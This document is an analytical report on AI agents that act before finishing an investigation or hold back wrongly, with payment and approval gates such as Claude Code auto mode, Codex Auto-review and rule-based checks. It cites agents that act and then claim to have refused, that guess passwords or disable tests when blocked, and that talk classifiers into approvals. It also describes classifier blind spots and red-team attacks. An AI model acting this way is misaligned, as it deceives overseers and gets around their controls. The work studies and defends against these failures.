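The table shows how often each model acted or gave up before finishing the investigation. The first two columns of figures cover single-action runs in which the agent tried to act. The last two cover runs in which it should have investigated and then taken no action.

| Model | Acted too soon, own harness | Acted too soon, Inspect | Stopped too soon, own harness | Stopped too soon, Inspect |
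|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% | 35.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% | 21.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 49.1% |

Agents usually acted correctly when they waited until their evidence was complete. In these cases, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth, DeepSeek in Inspect, succeeded 83.3% of the time. These cases may have been easier, so making agents wait every time would not necessarily raise their success to the same level. Still, when a single action went wrong, the agent had usually not finished investigating.

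Changing the harness can replace one error with the other. When GLM was moved from ZCode to Inspect, the share of single-action runs that failed because it acted too early fell from 66% to 29%, but the share that failed because it took no action rose from 1% to 37%. The overall failure rate hardly changed. A company that counted only premature payments would see a large improvement and miss the increase in payments that were due but never made.

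### When a decisive record is missing

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, without changing the task or the tools. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its own harness. Removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5–53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, although some of those calls may have come after the action.

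The agents responded more strongly to evidence against an action than to missing evidence. In 22 of the cases, the researchers changed a record so that it ruled out the action, which made the agents 55 to 70 points less likely to act. An agent might therefore withhold the supplier payment if the supplier said "that isn't our account", but send it if nobody answered the phone.

The researchers then kept the record unavailable and tried several ways of changing the agents' behaviour:

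- Presenting the relevant tool results together reduced the number of cases with an action from 23 to 18 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 14 for GLM and from 23 to 13 for Qwen. Only Qwen's reduction was statistically clear.
- An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of them. Nor did telling them that the task was urgent.
- Adding irrelevant records made the agents look up about one more item per run, but did not clearly change how often they acted.
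- When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases.

The last result is surprising because one might expect an assurance to make an agent more willing to act. Perhaps the assurance drew the agent's attention to a record it could see was missing, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The experiment had only 43 cases, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from the warning. Even so, the company shouldn't expect one more sentence in the agent's instructions to stop unsupported payments.

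It also shouldn't expect assurances to make agents cautious in general. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone falsely blamed earlier, correct work for a later problem. Agents damaged the correct work even though evidence supporting it was in their workspace. They should have left it alone and asked for the missing evidence. The supplier's email is similar, since it asks the agent to replace a bank account that may be correct. EnvTrustBench, a benchmark by Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), concerns the same weakness. Lin and colleagues describe it as testing whether agents check stale or manipulated observations against current evidence before wrongly acting on them.

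### Whether the researchers' lists are fair

SafeActBench counts an action as premature if the agent takes it before meeting requirements that the researchers wrote and the agent never saw. A sensible clerk might work from a shorter list and consider the same action justified. The benchmark's measure of complete investigation can also include using a prescribed source, so an agent could know enough and still be counted as acting too soon.

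Lin and colleagues checked for scoring errors in several ways. Two annotators reconstructed the requirements for 120 cases and agreed in 96% of them on whether the action had support. Reviewers judged 300 recorded actions for themselves and disagreed with the scoring program on only five. The researchers also replaced the original evidence in 175 runs with other evidence for the same facts, and the program accepted all 175 after they fixed an error in how it handled dates. These checks make it unlikely that scoring errors explain premature action rates of 37% or more. But the annotators and reviewers all belonged to the research team, so they may share its view of how much evidence is enough.

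The results are also limited because the lists were hidden from the agents, which had to work out for themselves what they needed to know. A company could give its agent the list. That should help, but the Gemini agent described earlier had a written procedure and still never opened the laboratory file it was supposed to check.

Other benchmarks measure restraint without a list of required lookups, using tasks in which the agent should notice a problem and refrain from acting. Their results support the same conclusion.

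### Holding back after seeing the problem

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated process to create 263 pairs of tasks for 42 simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. In the other, a single change to the instructions, data or tools means it should refuse or ask for clarification instead. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

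All 17 models got less than 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Agents did worst on conflicting evidence out of the eight kinds of problem, getting an average of 28% of pairs right. This is discouraging for the supplier payment, where the supplier file and the email conflict. They did best when they lacked a tool they needed, getting 67% right. They were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for information. Among pairs whose ordinary version they had done correctly, they held back properly in 57.2% of those involving a change and 58.6% of those asking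 for information.

Some failures happened because the agent acted before checking. Asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models cancelled the first flight before they noticed that the instructions for the second contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. But when the problem came to light during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

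Liu and colleagues also found that in 115 of the runs where the agent should have held back (2.6%), it acted and then claimed to have refused. That would be the worst outcome for the company, because staff who read that the agent had held a payment would have no reason to call the bank. More often, in 17.8% of runs, the agent held back but didn't say so. No money moves in that case, but the benchmark counts it as a failure because the user gets no warning.

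A simpler test is whether coding agents leave a program alone when it needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on reports of 200 bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35–65% of cases. Asking them to reproduce the bug first made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini do worse.

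Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was gone worked much better. Sonnet then left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. With either instruction to reproduce the bug, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of cases that it had been fixed. The results differed because only the second instruction made doing nothing an acceptable result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more computing time for reasoning had no significant effect.

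The better instruction also led agents to leave most broken code unchanged. In 150 cases, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a faulty one, so the agents did need to change the code. With the better instruction, Sonnet changed 18.7% of these broken programs and 19.5% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4 mini changed 6.4% of the broken programs and 11.5% of the correct ones. The two sets of bugs were not identical, and a faulty fix can look convincing. But on these figures, the instruction made the agents more cautious without enabling them to tell a finished repair from an unfinished one. An invoice agent with a similar instruction might hold more fraudulent payments simply because it held more payments overall.

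Agents can also respond badly when they have enough evidence that they can't proceed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, programming tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only folder. The agents gathered enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they kept trying until they ran out of steps.

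Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests, and every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs with these attempts from 3.89% to 0.68%. In ten cases, it also led an agent to give up on a temporary fault that had already cleared or soon would have.

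### Noticing what to ask

An agent might avoid many of these errors by asking a question whenever it lacked information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tests this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers removed information that only a person could supply, leaving three to five gaps in each task, such as an undefined term or two conflicting instructions. The agent can ask a simulated person, which supplies the missing information only if the question addresses one of the gaps.

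The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for missing information. "Gaps resolved" is the share of gaps that the model's questions filled.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Had to ask | Gaps resolved | Software tasks, full information | Had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
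| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The success rates somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark makes every gap essential, so an agent that resolves three out of four still fails. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, and no model resolved two-thirds of them. Between 26% and 57% of the agents' questions were relevant, so they asked about the wrong things as well as too little.

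The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude detected this more often, but in 45% of cases in one class of its failures, it detected that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Its questions and success rate improved on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Agents may therefore ask poor questions partly because their developers have rewarded them for finishing tasks.

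### Accuracy, costs and the choice to escalate

The experiments so far test whether agents notice a problem. An agent also has to weigh its remaining doubt against how bad a mistake would be. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in eight models, most of them small or no longer current. The models predicted the outcomes of real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. To separate this choice from the model's own confidence, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, for example 91%.

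A model's *implicit threshold* is the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A model with a low threshold acts readily. GPT-5-mini had an estimated threshold of 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%. Two models had estimated thresholds above 100%, which means that they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

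Under the formula from the threshold section, a default threshold of 53% is right if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% is right if it costs about 11 times as much. For the supplier payment, a $40,000 mistake costs 2,000 times as much as a $20 review, so the threshold should be higher than either default. The models weren't given the costs in this test, so their thresholds were not mistakes. But if a company doesn't tell its agent the costs, the agent will use the model's default threshold, whether or not it suits the task.

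DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low for one type of loan case and 27 too high for one type of content moderation case.

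Telling the models how much worse a mistake was than escalating helped mainly when they could also reason before deciding. If a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, an agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without being told this ratio, 63.9% when told it, and 78.8% when it could also reason. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%.

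Further training brought Qwen to almost 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But the training only taught it to multiply the stated error rate by the cost ratio. When no accuracy was stated, it made up a figure and was right in about 84% of cases. A company could do this simple calculation itself if it knew its agent's true accuracy, but companies usually don't know that figure.

### The case for leaving the decision with the agent

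The agent often has the most context. It has read the documents, tried the tools and seen the results, while a reviewer may see only a summary. HiL-Bench offers good evidence that this context matters. Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A person who reads only the description would probably miss many of the same gaps.

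However, context helps only if the agent acts on it. In AgentAbstain, most failures during the work came after the agent had received the decisive information, and Sonnet often edited code that it had recognised as correct. The agent's context may also include misleading material, such as a fraudster's email. There is therefore a good case for having the agent look for evidence and report doubts, but a weaker one for letting it decide alone that the evidence is complete.

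The agent is also fast and cheap. A person can't review every $40 refund, and a smart-home agent that waited for approval to turn off a heater would be of little use. When mistakes are small and easy to reverse, allowing a few premature actions may be better than checking every action. But speed is mainly a reason not to send everything to a person. A program can check whether the agent has read the ledger, and that takes far less time than the reading did.

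Paying the supplier without the call costs an average of $800, while calling first costs $64.80, including $15 for the call. If the agent skipped the call on 37% of invoices, the lowest rate of premature action in SafeActBench, the average cost would be about $337. Holding every invoice would cost only $196, so the agent would have to skip the call on fewer than about 18% of invoices to do better. That is about half the rate of the best combination in the benchmark, although benchmark rates won't carry over exactly to one company's invoices.

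Results so far are mixed on whether newer models do better, though the training experiments give some reason to expect it. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.5 got 52.5% of pairs right and GPT-5 got 49.6%. But among pairs whose ordinary version they had done correctly, GPT-5.5 held back properly in 59.8% and GPT-5 in 66.5%. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences this small may be chance. Liu and colleagues report that newer Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points. However, they compared the small models Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash with the newer and larger Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, so the improvement may come from size as much as from age. In SafeActBench, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted too soon at least as often as Qwen3.8-Flash.

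A company can test whether a new model is good enough. It could take 100 old invoices with changed bank details, remove the supplier's confirmation from half of them, and give them all to the agent in a copy of the payment system, with nobody available to answer the phone. The agent should pay the complete invoices and hold the rest. If it tried to pay none of the 50 incomplete ones, the company could be 95% confident that the agent would try to pay less than about 6% of such invoices. The result would apply only to that model in that harness, so the company would need to repeat the test whenever either changed.

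## Checks by rules and by a second model

An agent that sometimes decides to pay too soon can still be useful if it cannot send the money itself. A gate between the agent and the payment system checks each payment the agent proposes. The gate may be a reviewing model or a program that applies fixed rules.

A gate can't stop a payment if the agent has another way to make it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a vendor's gate that signs a permit for one exact action, so that the payment system can refuse any request without a permit. If the gate fails, the action doesn't run. Fatmi treats whether the agent's intent is correct as out of scope. A permit therefore shows that a payment passed the company's rules, but not that the rules were good or that the facts behind the payment were true.

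### A gate that applies rules

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, set out a rule-based gate in full. It receives each proposed action as a form with fixed fields: which agent is asking, what it wants to do and to what, for what purpose, in what circumstances, on what evidence and when. Each of the company's rules describes the actions it covers, gives a decision (allow, review or deny) and lists the kinds of evidence it requires. The gate then decides as follows:

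1. If any matching rule says deny, it denies the action.
2. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a matching rule says review, if a required kind of evidence is missing, or if no rule matches at all.
3. Otherwise, it allows the action.

The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. The amount of evidence makes no difference either, because only an acceptable item of the required kind counts. A small statistical model scores each item on factors such as the authority of its source, its age and its signature. The gate ignores items that score too low, but a high score never authorises an action by itself.

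Suppose the company writes three rules. The first denies payment of any invoice that the ledger shows as already paid. The second allows a payment to an approved supplier if there is a purchase order and a delivery record. The third covers payments to a new account, and also requires a note that the supplier confirmed the change in a call to the number on file.

| What the agent proposes, and the evidence | Decision | Reason |
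|---|---|---|
| Pay $40,000, with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's email | Review | No note of a call |
| The same, with ten more emails about the new account | Review | Emails are the wrong kind of evidence |
| The same, with a note of a call that confirmed the account | Allow | Every required item is present |
| The same, but the ledger shows a payment yesterday | Deny | Deny overrides everything else |
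| Record a $40,000 deposit with the supplier | Review | No rule covers deposits |

The rule for new accounts applies only if the account is marked as new on the form. If the agent fills in that field and has overlooked the change of account, no call will be required. The gate should compare the account number with the last one paid and fill in the field itself.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that an agent can't gain by leaving evidence out, because a missing item can change the decision from allow to review, but never from review to allow. This is true of required evidence, but the gate also checks whether documents contradict each other, so an agent that chose its own documents could gain by omitting one that contradicts the others. In the intended design, the company's record systems supply the evidence, which should prevent this.

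### What the rules cost

In 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave Govern made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The cases included forged signatures, outdated evidence and unknown actions. However, the answer key followed the same principles as the gate, so the result mostly confirms that the software does what its designers intended.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested the gate with one part removed at a time. Without the evidence requirements, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. Without the rule that deny takes priority, it wrongly allowed 21.2%, and without the rule that unknown actions go to review, 12.8%. These shares depend on the mix of cases the researchers generated, but each part caught errors that the others let through.

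For a smaller test, the researchers wrote 150 cases about public administration, company IT and data governance, based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged every case separately and agreed that 80 should be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. The gate again allowed nothing that it should have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. At $20 a review, the company would have spent $600 reviewing actions that both people would have allowed. Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, had the same error rate with equivalent rules. The errors came from the rules, which were more cautious than the two judges, rather than from the software. The researchers' own draft answers had also marked those 30 cases for review.

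Gemma 4 31B, a language model that received the facts of each case and summaries of the law but had no rules written for it, did better. It sent only one acceptable action to review and also allowed nothing that it should have stopped. In its three other errors, it sent cases to review that it should have denied. Only 70 of the cases called for stopping the action, so its true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 4%.

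### Returning the missing items to the agent

Sending every gap to a person is wasteful if the agent could fill it. When the only thing missing is a look at the payment ledger, a $20 review replaces a second of the agent's time. ECLoop, the control layer for coding agents in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, gives the agent a list of what is missing instead. It works like this:

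1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the program. It writes conditions, such as inspecting the functions that call a piece of code before editing it.
2. Software ties each condition to particular functions or files, and drops any that it can't check. Some conditions have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then is it clear which callers matter.
3. The agent reads, searches and runs diagnostics freely. Software records each command and its output and ticks off the conditions they satisfy. The agent can see which ones remain.
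4. When the agent proposes an edit or submits its work, the software checks the conditions for that action. If any are unmet, it postpones the action and returns the list.

An agent can't mark a condition as met just by claiming to have met it, because the software checks only what the agent ran and what results it got. The agent can still misunderstand what it read.

The researchers tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs, using two models and two kinds of agent software.

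| Model and agent software | Fixed without ECLoop | Fixed with ECLoop | Bugs gained | Bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The last column counts bugs that the agent fixed without ECLoop but not with it. Some of these losses may be chance, since an agent rarely does the same thing twice. The paper attributes mini-swe-agent's losses to the limit of three postponements. The agent kept proposing the same unsupported edit, which was wrong, until ECLoop reached the limit and let it through. Agents used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens with ECLoop, even counting those spent on writing the conditions, apparently because they wasted less effort on bad fixes.

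On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini fixed 68 with the complete system. It fixed 63 when ECLoop postponed actions but didn't show the agent a running list, and 58 when ECLoop showed the list but couldn't postpone actions. Postponing actions therefore helped more than showing the list, though the agent did best with both.

The main weakness is that the same model writes the conditions and does the work, so a danger it overlooks while fixing the bug may also be missing from its conditions. A list of conditions approved by the company avoids this. For the supplier payment, the gate could return "no confirmation of the new account from the number on file", and the agent could have someone call that number and then try again.

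### Claude Code's auto mode

Reviewing models are already in everyday use with coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces most of these requests. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, after tests that included a comparison with human reviewers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

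A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, and an allow rule usually lets it run, but auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any code at all.
2. Reading files, and editing them within the project, needs no review, with a few exceptions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described at launch, a quick check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
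4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it answers.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer.

The classifier receives much less information than the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except those that only look something up. It doesn't get the tool results, which keeps hostile text in a web page or file away from it. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

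By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live systems. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the specific action. For example, telling Claude "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough without naming the branch. Some denials are hard, meaning the classifier is designed never to approve the action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To take such an action anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

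After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the next request turns auto mode back on. If an agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user therefore ends up deciding, whereas ECLoop eventually lets the agent proceed. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

### How much auto mode misses

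At launch, Anthropic reported three tests of the classifier. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

The quick check alone missed 6.6% of those 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The slower check removed nearly all of these false alarms but let some dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to overwriting its history.

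*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found considerably more misses than Anthropic had reported. A major cause was file edits that the system never sent to the classifier, and even an excellent reviewing model can't catch actions it isn't given to review.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) announced a pilot in which the AI safety company looked for weaknesses in the classifier. According to Anthropic, Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

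Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, so results on the unseen ones are a better guide. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The improvement came largely from giving the classifier more information.

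### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and perhaps change those in its own workspace. It has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of documentation, explains that a separate reviewing agent can answer these requests in place of a person. The reviewer decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. OpenAI says that turning on Auto-review doesn't enlarge the sandbox or give Codex network access.

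The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI sensibly keeps it separate from the main agent, because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer has a single, narrower job.

OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. Fewer stops are convenient, but the approval rate is weak evidence of safety because it doesn't measure how many of the approved actions someone should have stopped.

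The best direct comparison comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which hostile instructions tried to make agents leak data or commit fraud. With Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when those models had no reviewer, so their result mostly reflects the agent rather than the classifier. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

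### Why an ordinary payment can pass

Auto mode and Auto-review check for actions that are dangerous or that nobody asked for. The supplier payment may be neither. The company has asked its agent to pay invoices, the supplier is approved, the amount matches the invoice, and the agent is using the payment tool as intended. The only problem is that nobody has established who owns the account.

If auto mode's classifier reviewed the payment, it would see the company's request and the tool call that sends $40,000 to an account. It would not see the email or the supplier file, because those are tool results, and it would not see that the agent had searched the ledger. If the agent used a tool to phone the supplier, the classifier might see that the phone call took place but not what the supplier said, so a run in which the supplier confirmed the account could look the same as one in which the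 supplier denied it.

The classifier might still block the payment because the user never named the account, but it would then also block genuine payments whose details came from the supplier file. Claude Code lets a company's own software attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read, so the company could pass on the outcome of the call. Anthropic built auto mode for programming and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

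### A reviewing model that judges the evidence

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested gates that examine the evidence. An agent handled 90 simulated banking tasks three times under each of three arrangements. The first used only structural checks, such as whether the tool exists and the call has valid arguments. The second, a generative gate, added a written verdict on each proposed change from the same language model that ran the agent. The third, a typed-choice gate, used a commercial model called Jev, which picks one of the available verdicts and gives a probability for each.

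Both models saw the bank's policy, the conversation, the tool results, the proposed action and the agent's reasons. They were to block the action if the evidence ruled it out, send it to review if required evidence was missing, and otherwise allow it. No person reviewed any of the actions, and a block and a review had the same effect. The agent received a generic message and could make two more proposals, and a third refusal ended the run.

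The agent completed 121 of 270 scheduled runs with structural checks, 81 with the generative gate and 70 with the typed-choice gate. The results of another 10, 7 and 7 runs are unknown, but the ranking would be the same whatever they were. In a smaller test of 30 tasks with Gemini as the agent, the figures were 15, 13 and 8.

Much of this loss came from a length limit. The system automatically refused any proposal whose accompanying material was longer than 90,000 bytes, without showing it to a model. As a result, the generative gate gave a usable verdict on only 70% of proposals and the typed-choice gate on 74%. The generative gate ended 71 runs with a third refusal, and in 67 of them every refusal was for length. The same was true of 57 of the 108 runs that the typed-choice gate ended. Over 98% of the verdicts the models returned were valid, so a company that looked only at those verdicts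 would not notice the problem.

Khatchadourian tested the verdicts themselves by writing 108 situations in which fixed rules gave the right answer and asking each gate about each one three times. The table leaves out unusable answers.

| How often the gate allowed the action | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
|---|---|---|
| The rules permitted it | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
| Required evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
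| The rules forbade it | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

The typed-choice gate gave more consistent answers, but it often repeated the same wrong answer. It never allowed a forbidden action, but a third of the time it allowed one that lacked evidence. That error matters most for the supplier payment, more than any other error, because a forged email usually leaves the company with missing evidence rather than proof of fraud.

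The typed-choice gate was also cheaper, by an average of 0.43 cents a run on the tasks with complete data. Over 270 runs that would save about $1.20, with 11 fewer tasks completed. Some of the saving may come from runs stopping earlier without finishing the task. These figures leave out staff time, which would cost most companies far more.

The experiment doesn't show that structural checks are safer, because it counted a run as a success if it ended with the right result, even if the agent had acted too soon on the way. It also doesn't show that evidence gates must lower the success rate this much. These gates sent a generic refusal, whereas ECLoop named the missing items and raised the success rate. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the message alone, but a specific refusal is very easy to try.

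### How each kind of gate fails

A rule misses whatever it wasn't written to cover, such as a split bill, and it can't distinguish a firm confirmation from a hesitant one. But it gives the same answer every time, and a company that finds a gap can close it by adding one more rule.

A reviewing model may notice a problem that nobody anticipated, but its answers depend on things that should be irrelevant. Khatchadourian changed only the identifiers and layout of the material, leaving the facts alone. Beyond its ordinary variation, the typed-choice gate changed its verdict about 10 percentage points more often than the generative gate did. (The margin of error was wide, from 1 to 20 points.)

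The agent's own arguments can also sway a reviewer. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent proposed giving a customer a referral bonus after the offer had expired. The typed-choice gate approved this in 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's reasons, and in 1 of 20 without them. Removing the reasons also shortened the material, which may explain part of the difference. The generative gate blocked all of these requests. But when the current date was missing, the generative gate approved the bonus in 20 of 40 requests, and the typed-choice gate approved it in all 40.

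A reviewer has to read the evidence to judge it, but may then be misled by the fraudster's email or the agent's justifications. For the invoice, the company could give the reviewer the supplier file with its history of changes, the purchase order and the record of the phone call, and leave out the email's text and the agent's justifications. A persuasive email then couldn't mislead the reviewer, although a bad phone call still could.

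Using a different model from the agent's is a sensible precaution against shared blind spots, but it doesn't guarantee a better reviewer. The typed-choice gate came from a different developer and was much worse at judging missing evidence than the agent's own model.

### Using both

Rules should run first because they are fast and predictable. VeriWeave Govern's service took about 10 milliseconds per request, while Gemma took over a second. The reviewing model can then assess what a lookup can't determine, such as whether the person on the phone knew about the new account.

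For large payments, the model should only be able to make the decision stricter. The company can treat its verdict as one more rule that can require a review or deny the payment, but can't allow it. A mistake by the model can then cause an unnecessary review costing $20 or delay a payment, but it can't release $40,000 that the rules would have held. If the model also produces a risk score, the company can use past cases to set a cut-off for review.

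A second check also stops more genuine payments. If the rules and the model each wrongly stopped 5% of genuine payments, and their errors were independent, about 9.8% would be held up. If each also independently missed 5% of frauds, only 0.25% of frauds would get past both. That figure would not hold if both relied on the same mistaken note of a phone call, because their errors would no longer be independent.

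A model that can only add reviews cannot remove needless ones, and in the Austrian and EU cases Gemma could have released at least 29 of the 30. Letting it do so makes sense for a $40 refund. For a $40,000 payment the risk is too high, because with only 70 cases as evidence, the wrong-approval rate could be as high as 4%. It is better to find out why the rules keep sending harmless payments to review. If most of them involve suppliers that have moved to another branch of the same bank, someone can write a rule for that and test it on past invoices before it goes live.

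## When to ask a person, and what to show them

Sending a doubtful payment to a person helps only if that person can tell a bad payment from a good one. The earlier calculations assumed that the $20 reviewer always could, but experiments from 2026 suggest that real reviewers often can't, at least when they get only a short prompt and an approve button.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it compared the reviewing model with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

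| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

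Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them. But testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so part of the drop may come from fast clickers making up more of the group that reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

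Data from ordinary use looks similar. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because most single requests are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

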